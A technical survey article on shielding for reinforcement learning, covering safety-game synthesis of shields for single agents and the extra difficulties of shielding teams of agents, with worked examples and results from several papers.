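# Multi-agent shielding: enforcing safety constraints on several reinforcement-learning agents at once

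## How a shield keeps one learning agent safe

Multi-agent shielding methods hold several learning agents to a fixed safety requirement while they act in the same environment. A shield is a component that removes or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, during training and in use. Its designers compute it beforehand from a model of the environment and an exact statement of what must never happen, so its guarantee does not depend on how well the agent has learned. The idea began in hardware design, where Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues attached shields to circuits they could not fully verify (*Shield Synthesis*, 2015). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied it to a single learning agent (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017), and researchers have been extending it to teams since 2019. The team methods reuse the single-agent construction, and much of their difficulty arises where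 that construction assumes there is only one agent.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through repeated interaction with an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

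The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance, so it has to try actions to learn what they do, including some that look worse than the best one it has found so far. Many of the accidents happen during this exploration.

The obvious remedy is a penalty for accidents, and on paper it can work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large the penalty must be when actions have no random effects. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between m and M, that an unsafe action leads to an accident within n steps, and that after an accident the agent receives −C at every step for ever. An unsafe action then brings at most (M(1 − γⁿ) − γⁿC)/(1 − γ), while a safe one can bring at least m/(1 − γ). Every optimal policy is therefore safe once

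C > (M − m)/γⁿ − M.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if accidents follow within 10 steps, and about 193 if they can take 50 steps.

But this result concerns the optimal policy, which an agent in training does not have yet. The agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. *ROSARL* (2023) points out that penalties that are too small leave behaviour unsafe, while overly large ones can slow learning. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a hand-written reward may miss a detail that matters for safety, and that even with a correct reward, a trained policy can fail in states unlike those it met in training.

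An agent can perform well and still be unsafe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Over five runs, the unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The penalty of 1 was small, but when Alshiekh and colleagues used large penalties in a different grid world, the unshielded agent never reached the reward that the other agents reached.

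### From circuits to learning agents

A chip design may be too complex for anyone to prove that it always works correctly, or may contain parts from a supplier who does not disclose the source code. Bloem and colleagues proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit that reads the design's inputs and outputs and overwrites an output when necessary.

The running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but the shield enforces only three requirements: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A shield for all three took a fraction of a second to compute and has 5 memory elements and 41 logic gates.

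A shield should have two properties, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the combined system always satisfies the requirements. A shield that kept the traffic lights on both roads red forever would be correct, but no traffic could move. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it has to, since the design presumably does many useful things that nobody wrote into the requirements.

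A design can make a move that breaks no rule but makes a later violation unavoidable, so a shield that acted only at the violation would be too late. The circuit shields therefore act when the design would leave the set of states from which safety is still attainable.

After a correction, a hardware shield had to infer the design's intended behavior, so Bloem and colleagues built machinery to track every plausible interpretation and to limit the deviation to k steps in a row. The version by Alshiekh and colleagues has no such machinery, because a learning agent observes the state that follows a correction and chooses again from there.

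### Building the shield

The construction starts with a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time. X p means that p holds at the next step, G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p means that p holds at some point, and p U q means that p holds until q does. For example, G(r ∨ X g) requires that at every step, r holds at that step or g holds at the next.

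A property is a safety property if every infinite run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety property. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, because the drone may still arrive after any finite delay.

Their worked case is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, which gives G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100), and to spare the valve each new setting must last at least three seconds. For the closing of the valve this reads

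G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

with a matching formula for its opening. The agent's task is to heat the water cheaply, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the level.

A standard procedure converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the property. Its states record whatever past information is needed to check the property, such as how long ago the valve last switched.

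The designer then supplies a coarse model of the environment. For the tank, it includes the level and the bounds on the two flows, but not energy. The model only has to list every next state that could follow each state and action, without their probabilities. It can be finite and small even when the real environment has infinitely many states.

The designer next combines the automaton and the model into a single product graph, in which each state pairs one automaton state with one model state. For the tank, this graph has 602 states. The designer then sets up a two-player safety game on the graph. In each round, the agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent, the environment, picks any outcome the model permits. The agent wins if play never reaches an error state. The game treats chance as an opponent so that a winning strategy is safe under every outcome the model permits.

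Solving the game means throwing out losing states until none are left. Let W₀ be the set of all states that are not error states. Then, round by round,

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states s in Wᵢ that have some action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wᵢ.

The process discards a state when, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to an already discarded state. It eventually stops because the graph is finite. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that its running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe forever. In any state of W, the shield allows an action if all of its possible outcomes lie in W and forbids it otherwise.

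For the tank, the rule prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the forbidden 100. The 93-litre limit comes from solving the game and was not written into the requirement.

### A car and a wall

A smaller example can be solved by hand. A car at distance d from a wall has a speed v of 0, 1 or 2. At each step it brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, changing v by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits. Then d falls by the new v. The car crashes if d reaches 0 or less, so the safety property is G(d > 0).

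The first set, W₀, contains every state with d of at least 1. The next step is to find states in W₀ with no safe action. At (1,2), distance 1 and speed 2, braking gives speed 1 and distance 0, which is a crash, and keeping the same speed also causes a crash. So (1,2) is losing, although the car has not hit anything yet. At (1,1), braking reduces the speed to 0 and the car stops one cell short of the wall. At (2,2), braking leads to (1,1), from which the car can stop.

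The next round looks for states that (1,2) drags down with it. A car can enter (1,2) from (3,2) by keeping its speed or from (3,1) by accelerating. Both states have other options, since braking at (3,2) leads to (2,1) and keeping speed at (3,1) leads there too. Neither drops out, and the process ends. The winning region is every state with d of at least 1 except (1,2), and the shield allows the following:

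| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | brake | (losing) |
| 2 | keep, accelerate | brake, keep | brake |
| 3 | keep, accelerate | brake, keep | brake |
| 4 or more | keep, accelerate | brake, keep, accelerate | brake, keep |

In state (3,2), keeping speed causes no immediate crash, but it takes the car to distance 1 with speed 2, where a crash follows one step later whatever the car does. A monitor that checked only the next state for a collision would allow this. The shield forbids it because (1,2) lies outside the winning region.

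So far the environment has had no moves. Now suppose the road is icy and a moving car may slide one cell further than its speed. Braking at (2,2) could then leave the car at distance 1 or 0, so (2,2) also becomes losing. A car at speed 2 now has to brake at distance 5, since keeping its speed there could end in (2,2). The result is the same whether the slide happens every other time or once in a million steps. If the model also let the brakes fail at any step, the only winning states would be those where the car stands still, and the shield would never let it move. Later shields for probabilistic safety try to be less restrictive by tolerating a small risk.

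### Masking actions or replacing them

During training, a shield can use the same winning region either before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield that masks actions gives the agent a list of allowed actions beforehand. A shield that replaces actions checks the agent's choice afterwards and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding, while later papers mostly call them pre-shielding and post-shielding.

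Masking leaves the final decision with the agent, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Replacement works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns, but it is harder to decide what the agent should learn from an action it did not choose.

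Suppose the agent picks action a, and the shield executes action b instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of crediting a. The trainer can punish a, so that the agent learns to avoid it without experiencing its consequences, or can give a the reward that b earned, which leaves the agent no reason to avoid a. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield executed, because otherwise the link between actions and rewards becomes unclear.

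Evidence is mixed on whether to penalize an agent when the shield corrects it. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and a third method, projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Their tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small quadrotor. Replacement did best on average over five learning algorithms, and a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. But in the 15-by-9 grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only agent that found the best route was trained without such penalties. That agent also ranked three actions at each step, so the shield could execute the agent's second or third choice before imposing a different action. These tasks are all small, and whether to penalize corrections probably has to be decided case by case.

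A Markov decision process combined with a fixed shield is another Markov decision process. An algorithm proven to converge on such processes is therefore still guaranteed to converge under a shield, provided that the agent can observe any relevant part of the shield's state and that the shield's corrections do not change over time.

### Why there is one most permissive shield

A shield is more permissive than another if it forbids less. For safety properties, the rule above produces the single most permissive shield. Any action the rule forbids has a possible outcome outside W, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does afterwards, so no safe shield can allow that action. A shield that allows every other action is safe, because all of their outcomes stay inside W. It follows that if two shields are each safe, a shield that allows whatever either of them allows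 is safe too.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action carries a non-zero probability of violation no matter how the agent continues. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) treats the same fact as well known in game theory, where banning moves from winning to non-winning states still allows every winning strategy of a safety game. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, list safety and maximal permissiveness as the two guarantees of the classical shield.

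The rule also depends only on the current state of the product, so the finished shield can be a lookup table like the one for the car.

No largest set of permissions enforces a liveness property. A drone that must eventually deliver its package may hover for any finite number of steps, but not forever. Any set of permissions that rules out hovering forever could therefore be enlarged to allow a longer finite wait.

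### What the guarantee needs

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in the winning region W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so the shield never leaves the agent without a move, and every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in W. The system therefore never reaches an error state, whatever the agent has learned. The proof holds only if the model covers every transition that can occur, the system starts in W, and the shield acts at every step.

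The shield's safety guarantee depends mostly on the model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to over-approximate the real system. It must include every transition that can happen and may include others, though these can make the shield needlessly restrictive. In the car example, a shield computed for a dry road lets a car at distance 4 keep speed 2. On ice, that car may slide to distance 1 with speed 2, which is a losing state. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any play in which the environment departs from the model counts as won by the agent, so the guarantee ends at that point. The proof also doesn't cover perception errors. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of states marked as collisions but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

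If the system starts outside the winning region, or something the model left out pushes it outside, no rule can restore the guarantee. For these cases, designers define a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

The shield also has to stay on after training, because a policy trained while the shield replaced its unsafe actions may still pick such actions and rely on the shield to correct them. If the agent received the ordinary reward for the corrected steps, nothing in training discouraged it from picking unsafe actions. An agent that was punished for them probably avoids most of them, but Alshiekh and colleagues stress that some may remain in the final policy.

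### Early results and later qualifications

The 2017 experiments included a simulated driving task in which a car controlled by a neural network learned to circle a block. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the water tank, shielded agents reached the best policy considerably sooner than unshielded ones. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without divers on board. This removed the violations and left the score unchanged.

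Koenighofer and colleagues later reported more mixed effects on learning. In one demonstration, a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone that was modelled as actively trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hardest part of the task. In another, wind could push the drone towards buildings, and the shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour and lowered its final reward. They also warn that a strict shield can keep an agent from exploring states that would have helped it understand the task.

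The number of states in the model also limits shielding. Shields have been computed for models with billions of states, according to Koenighofer and colleagues, but realistic environments may require far more, even after the designer removes everything irrelevant to safety. Tempest, the shield-synthesis tool that Pranger and Könighofer connected to standard learning software in 2026, still works on explicit lists of states, which they say is why it remains restricted to small state spaces.

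## Why several learning agents are harder to shield

A team of learning agents acts in a Markov game, the standard extension of the Markov decision process to several decision-makers. A Markov game consists of n agents, a set of states and, for each agent i, a set of actions Aⁱ and a reward Rⁱ. At each time step, all the agents choose their actions simultaneously, forming a joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). The probability P(s′ | s, a) of the next state and the agents' rewards depend on the whole joint action, so an agent can do badly because of what another agent did. In some Markov games the agents compete, while in cooperative ones they all try to maximise the same total reward.

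In theory, the construction for one agent also works for several. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) describes how the designer treats the team as a single player whose moves are joint actions, and solves the same safety game against the environment. The result is a central shield, which sees the state and the actions of all agents and corrects joint actions. Like the shield for one agent, it is the most permissive safe shield. In practice, designers often cannot compute this shield, and agents can use it only if they can communicate.

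### Too many combinations

Suppose robots move on a grid of 100 cells, and each can stay in place or move in one of four directions.

| Robots | Joint actions | Joint positions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10²⁰ |

The graph of the safety game grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a small grid of 100 cells, five robots already have 10 billion joint positions. Ten robots have 10²⁰, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ if no two can share a cell. Both numbers are far beyond the billions of states that existing shields have handled.

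A good abstraction reduces the number of states a shield must track. To prevent collisions between two robots, a shield needs only their relative position, which has 19 × 19 = 361 possible values on a 10-by-10 grid, compared with 10,000 pairs of absolute positions. Melcer and colleagues used relative positions to build one shield that worked on four different maps. Even so, for two agents, their synthesis tool produced 71,130 states before they removed the duplicate and unreachable ones, and 170,348 for a task in which the agents had momentum. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues had earlier used the same four maps in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) and failed to compute a central shield for more than two agents.

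The same growth appears in a line of cars. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, required every car to stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. Each extra car adds a speed and a distance to the state. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, they stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. It finished in 78 minutes after they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres.

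The number of joint actions also makes learning harder. With ten cars, nine agents that each choose among three accelerations have 19,683 joint actions. Brorholt and colleagues trained a single policy to choose for all nine, but it drove only slightly better than cars that acted at random, and more training did not help.

### Actions that are safe only in combination

Two robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway that has room for one. Each can wait (0) or go (1), and they collide only if both go.

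| | Robot 2 waits (0) | Robot 2 goes (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 waits (0)** | safe | safe |
| **Robot 1 goes (1)** | safe | collision |

A central shield forbids (1,1) and allows the other three joint actions. Suppose instead that each robot has its own shield, which lists that robot's allowed actions, and that neither robot knows what the other will choose.

Suppose each robot's list allows any action that is safe together with at least one action of the other robot. Going is then on both lists, because (1,0) and (0,1) are safe. Both lists are {0, 1}, and nothing prevents the robots from choosing the unsafe pair (1,1). Brorholt and colleagues use the same pattern to show that a designer cannot simply compute each agent's shield from that agent's part of the safe states.

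A stricter test allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Going fails this test because the other robot might go too, so both lists shrink to {0}. The only joint action left is (0,0), which is safe, but neither robot ever gets through the door. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) works through this case with a team reward that favours (1,0), so the strict test removes the best safe action.

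No other way of drawing up the lists can keep all three safe joint actions. Separate lists always permit an action rectangle, a set of the form

R = R¹ × R² × … × Rⁿ,

where Rⁱ is the non-empty list of agent i and every combination of listed actions is possible. In the table, a rectangle is a choice of rows and columns together with all the cells where they cross. The three safe cells form an L. Any rectangle that contains both (1,0) and (0,1) has "go" on both lists, so it contains (1,1) too. The two largest safe rectangles are

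{0, 1} × {0} = {(0,0), (1,0)} and {0} × {0, 1} = {(0,0), (0,1)}.

Each of them gives one robot the right of way and makes the other wait.

A single agent has one most permissive shield because merging two safe shields always produces another safe shield. That argument fails here, because merging the lists of these two rectangles produces {0, 1} × {0, 1}, which includes the collision. No pair of lists is therefore best, and the choice of which robot yields can determine how much reward the team can earn. Later methods grow a rectangle step by step from one safe joint action, or recover (1,0) by having robot 2 commit to waiting.

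With more agents the gap can widen. If ten robots share the doorway, the central shield allows 11 joint actions, since either no robot goes or exactly one does. A safe rectangle can have "go" on only one of the ten lists, so it allows at most 2. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule with an even wider gap, which requires an even number of agents to pick a given action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 of the 1,024 joint actions satisfy the rule. But an agent with both actions on its list could make the number odd by switching, so every safe rectangle contains a single joint action. The strict test leaves no actions at all. These are extreme cases, and Melcer and colleagues note that the safe joint actions usually form a rectangle where agents are not in each other's way.

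Some safety properties are also impossible for an agent to guarantee alone, whatever its list contains. In the line of cars, a car in the middle cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. After such a crash it stands still and can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. A local shield belongs to a single agent and uses only what that agent observes. No such shield exists for the middle car unless it can rely on the driver behind not to hit it, even if it can see the car behind.

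Adalat and colleagues had this problem in three of their six test environments, where no set of lists passes the strict test. In one of them, Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third agent runs through. A holder could step off its plate at any moment, so a shield that allows for everything the holders might do can never let the runner enter a doorway.

### What each agent can see

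The two robots at the door each knew both positions, but many agents observe only part of the state. The usual model for a team of such agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It adds to the Markov game a set of possible observations for each agent and the probability of each combination of observations. All agents share one reward, and each acts on its own observations. If two states look the same to an agent and its shield has no memory, the shield allows the same actions in both.

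Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) give a small example in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. Two agents each choose between actions a and b. In one state they must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the two states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action as a in both states, agent 2 must choose a in the first state and b in the second. It has no safe action because it cannot tell which state it is in. If the designer instead fixes agent 2's action as a, agent 1 can adapt its action to the state, and the team is safe.

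Both designs use a safe rectangle in each state. The first fails because its two rectangles are incompatible given what agent 2 can see. A designer therefore cannot choose the rectangle for each state separately, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. For agents with different observations, the general problem of computing separate shields is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always finish with a correct answer. Melcer and colleagues propose an algorithm that always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure where a safe set of shields may exist.

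Shielding several agents is also harder when the shield's rules depend on past events, as with the hot-water tank, whose shield tracks how long ago the valve last switched. Melcer and colleagues (2022) consider several agents that each control a valve. They can all see the water flowing through every valve, but not whether another agent's valve is open, and an open valve sometimes passes no water by chance. An agent that sees no flow therefore cannot tell whether a teammate has closed its valve. If the shield's next state depends on that, the agent no longer knows which rules apply, even when every individual action is safe regardless of what the others do.

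### Teammates that keep learning

An agent that ignores its teammates treats them as part of the environment. At the doorway, the transition probabilities that robot 1 experiences are

P(s′ | s, a¹) = Σ π²(a² | s) · P(s′ | s, a¹, a²),

where the sum runs over the actions a² of robot 2, and π² is robot 2's policy. The doorway itself never changes, but whenever robot 2 updates π², the left-hand side changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

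Suppose neither robot has a shield and robot 2 goes 90% of the time early in training. Robot 1 collides in nine of ten attempts to go, so it learns to wait. Robot 2 has been in the same collisions, so it learns to wait as well. Robot 1's best action is now to go, but its estimates are based on robot 2's earlier behavior. If both robots discover at about the same time that the doorway is free, they start colliding again.

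Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's own action, and that this relationship does not change. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that learn independently violate this assumption and, outside some special settings, may never converge, although they often do well enough in practice. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in cooperative teams, where a change in teammates' policies can make past experience a poor guide to the future.

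A shield computed from the safety game does not have this problem. Its safety proof does not refer to any policy, so it covers all of them, good or bad, including policies that change at every step. Brorholt and colleagues state as a formal result that every policy acting under a shield is safe. With local shields, an agent's safety may still depend on the others keeping to their lists. Under {0, 1} × {0}, robot 1 can go through the door whatever robot 2 has learned, as long as robot 2's shield is on.

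The shield does not make the learning problem stationary, because teammates can still change their behaviour within the actions it allows. A fixed shield preserves a single-agent algorithm's convergence guarantee, but there is usually no such guarantee for several agents, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues relied on experiments. In their tests, learning converged both with and without a central shield.

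### Safe but stuck

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone. Higher penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions between independent learners, and on two of the four maps the agents gave up on reaching their targets to avoid the penalty. A shield can cause similar behaviour, because both robots at the doorway satisfy the safety property if they wait forever.

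Robotics researchers distinguish two ways a team can get stuck. In a deadlock, all the agents involved are blocked, like the two waiting robots. In a livelock, the agents keep moving and reacting to each other but make no progress (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025). Two people who meet in a corridor and repeatedly step to the same side are in a livelock until one of them stops. A collision violates a safety property, whereas deadlock and livelock violate the liveness property that the agents eventually reach their goals.

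In work on shields, "deadlock" also has the narrower meaning of a state with no legal action. A correct shield prevents this, but it can still allow only actions that bring no agent closer to its goal.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured how large this difference can be. They placed two agents on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles and let them choose at random among their allowed actions. Each agent could see up to two cells away.

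| Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which both agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| Conservative | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 0% | 92.9% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the conservative one mostly made the agents stay where they were, and they reached their targets less often than with no shield. The permissive shield depended on what the agents could see. When Yang and Yoshida took away the agents' view of the grid, it ran out of actions it could guarantee to be safe in 32.5% of runs, while the conservative shield never did. The test is crude because the agents chose actions at random, but it shows that counting collisions is not enough to judge a shield.

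Learning can get a team out of some standstills, since waiting earns no reward. It cannot help when waiting is the only action on the lists, as with {0} × {0} at the doorway. A designer could add a deadline to the safety property, such as "some robot goes through within 20 steps", but the shield would then need a counter, which makes the game larger, and a suitable deadline may not be obvious. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of robots in tight spaces, finds that designers usually treat progress as a soft constraint and often treat safety as a hard one. According to *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), a general method for guaranteeing both without a central controller or a fixed order of priority remains a challenge, even for robots that can communicate.

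### What designers trade

Ideally, a multi-agent shield would fully guarantee safety, be permissive, scale to many agents, and work without communication. The central shield guarantees safety and is permissive, but its size grows exponentially and it requires every agent's intended action as input. Lists that pass the strict test guarantee safety without communication, but they are less permissive, and in some environments no such lists exist. Designers can also weaken the guarantee. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which covers methods for continuous systems, finds that strong enforcement often requires detailed knowledge of the system and makes agents overcautious, while purely learned methods scale more easily but guarantee less.

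## The first multi-agent shields: one for the whole team, or one for each region, 2019 to 2021

When two robots are about to enter the same narrow doorway, a shield can prevent the collision by stopping either one. The first multi-agent shields each covered the whole team, so unlike single-agent shields, they needed a rule for choosing which agent to correct. In 2021, researchers also began dividing the environment into regions, each with its own shield, because a single shield for the whole team was too large to compute for more than a few agents.

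### Putting a price on corrections

*Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) adapted the hardware shields of 2015 to teams. Its main example is a warehouse where drones carry packages from shelves to a loading area and regularly visit a charging station. A person or a planning program assigns the tasks, and the shield overwrites any assignment that would, for instance, send two drones into the same row of shelves. The drones do not learn, but the safety guarantee holds whatever rules the agents follow.

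The 2015 work assumed that the design was correct and that external faults sometimes corrupted its outputs. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead assumed a bug in how the agents interact. Engineers often build agents separately, each for its own goal, and may overlook what happens when they interact.

The designer chooses a cost function to compare possible corrections. The cost depends on the outputs the agents chose and the outputs the shield let through, and it is zero when they are the same. A Boolean cost is 1 if the shield changes any output, while a counting cost is the number of agents whose outputs it changes. If both robots at the doorway try to go, stopping one has a cost of 1 under either function, while stopping both has a cost of 1 under the Boolean function and 2 under the counting function. The designer can also assign a higher cost to correcting some agents than others.

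One correction may require more corrections later, so Bharadwaj and colleagues add up the cost over a deviation period, a run of consecutive steps in which the shield's output differs from the agents' choice. Under the counting cost, holding one drone back for three steps has a cost of 3 and diverting two drones for a single step has a cost of 2, so the second plan has the lower cost even though it affects more drones. A shield is locally optimal if no other shield has a lower worst-case cost for a deviation period, whatever has happened so far. This criterion ignores errors that occur after the period ends, so it suits systems where errors are rare.

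If the agents could choose wrongly at every step, the shield might have to correct them forever, and the worst-case cost would be infinite. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore assume that the agents make at most b wrong choices in a row. The cost guarantee depends on this bound, but the shield keeps the agents safe even if they exceed it.

The synthesis has three steps:

1. Solve a safety game built from the requirements. Two flags record whether the agents' output was wrong and whether the shield changed it, and the game forbids any change to a correct output. The solution contains every safe way to correct the agents.
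2. Add a counter for consecutive wrong outputs, which runs from 0 to b + 1.
3. Among the safe corrections, choose those with the lowest worst-case cost per deviation period.

The game has no separate model of the environment, so the requirements have to include any fact about how the world responds to the agents.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with two agents and one charging cell, and on a simulated warehouse with three drones that each choose among 17 precomputed flight paths.

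| Task | Bound b | Game states | Time to find all safe corrections | Time to find the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two agents | 2 | 887 | 245 s | 67 s |
| Grid, two agents | 5 | 3,456 | 245 s | 830 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 s | 3,019 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 s | 9,822 s |

With three drones, the total time already reached up to 3.7 hours. The last step took more than three times as long when the limit on wrong choices in a row rose from two to five, because the counter multiplies the number of states.

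In the grid task, an agent may not enter the charging cell in the step after the other agent leaves it, and the shield's penalty is higher for correcting agent 1 than for correcting agent 2. In one run, agent 2 heads for the cell while agent 1 is still charging, and the shield holds agent 2 back. At the next step, the shield forces agent 1 out and makes agent 2 wait once more. This incurs the higher penalty, but it clears the way for agent 2 and ends the shield's deviation from the agents' chosen actions.

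With unequal costs, the shield may correct the same agent repeatedly. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also define a fair shield. The definition uses minimal correcting sets, which are the smallest groups of agents whose outputs the shield must change to make the joint output safe. When both robots try to enter the doorway, there are two such sets, {robot 1} and {robot 2}. If an agent belongs to one available set but not to another infinitely often, a fair shield must leave that agent's output unchanged on infinitely many of those occasions.

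This requirement is weak, since a shield that stops robot 1 a thousand times for every time it stops robot 2 still counts as fair. Enforcing fairness also requires two extra flags per agent, which can multiply the number of game states by 4ⁿ for n agents, or by 64 for the three drones. The experiments tested only locally optimal shields, so they don't show how well fair shields work in practice.

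### Braking as few robots as possible

The shield in *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) checks safety one state at a time while the robots move, instead of solving a game in advance. It builds on model predictive shielding, a method for a single robot described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). That method combines a learned policy with a simple backup policy that is known to keep the robot safe when starting from certain states. Before each step, the shield predicts where the learned policy would take the robot. If the backup policy could still keep the robot safe after that step, the robot follows the learned policy. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

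The robots in the multi-agent version drive on a plane and choose their acceleration and steering angle. Under the backup policy, each robot brakes as hard as possible and then stands still. A state is recoverable if all the robots can follow this policy and stop without hitting an obstacle or each other. The shield tests this by simulating up to 120 steps of 0.025 time units each. The total of 3 time units is exactly how long a robot needs to brake from its top speed of 3 at the maximum deceleration of 1.

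The recoverable states are a subset of the winning region because the simulation tries only one way of staying safe. If a robot could avoid a crash by swerving but not by braking, its state counts as irrecoverable. The shield is therefore less permissive than one computed from a game, but it needs far less computation. The two sets are the same for the car driving towards a wall, because braking is always its best defence.

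The simplest way to shield several robots is to treat the team as one large robot. If the next state would be irrecoverable, every robot brakes, even one far from the danger. Zhang and colleagues instead decide separately whether each robot brakes or follows its learned policy. Ideally, the shield would keep as many robots as possible on their learned policies while keeping the next state recoverable. But N robots have 2ᴺ combinations of these choices, so the shield uses a greedy search.

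The search starts with every robot on its learned policy and simulates what would happen if all of them braked from the next state onwards. If that would be safe, the robots proceed. Otherwise, the shield assigns the backup policy to each robot that could not recover and repeats the test. One round is often not enough, because a braking robot can get in another's way. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. Once it brakes, the robot on the right would run into it, so that one has to brake too, while the robot on the left carries on.

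If the next state is still irrecoverable but the test finds no further robot to switch, the shield makes all the robots brake. Each failed round switches at least one robot or ends in this fallback, so the search needs at most N + 1 simulations. For ten robots, that is 11 instead of 1,024.

The greedy search can brake more robots than necessary. If two robots drive straight at each other, neither can recover, so both brake, even where stopping one would have been enough. If their learned policies keep steering them at each other, the method has no way to resolve the deadlock.

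The safety proof assumes that the current state is recoverable, so braking every robot leads to a safe stop. After one step of braking, the robots are still on their way to that stop, so the next state is recoverable too. The search therefore always has at least one safe option. It accepts an option only if the next state is recoverable, so the robots remain safe for as long as the shield runs.

Every part of this argument relies on an accurate simulation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robots start at rest and that their motion is known exactly and not random. A central controller must also know each robot's state and what its learned policy would do. Brorholt and colleagues later criticised this central control, which they say keeps the method from scaling.

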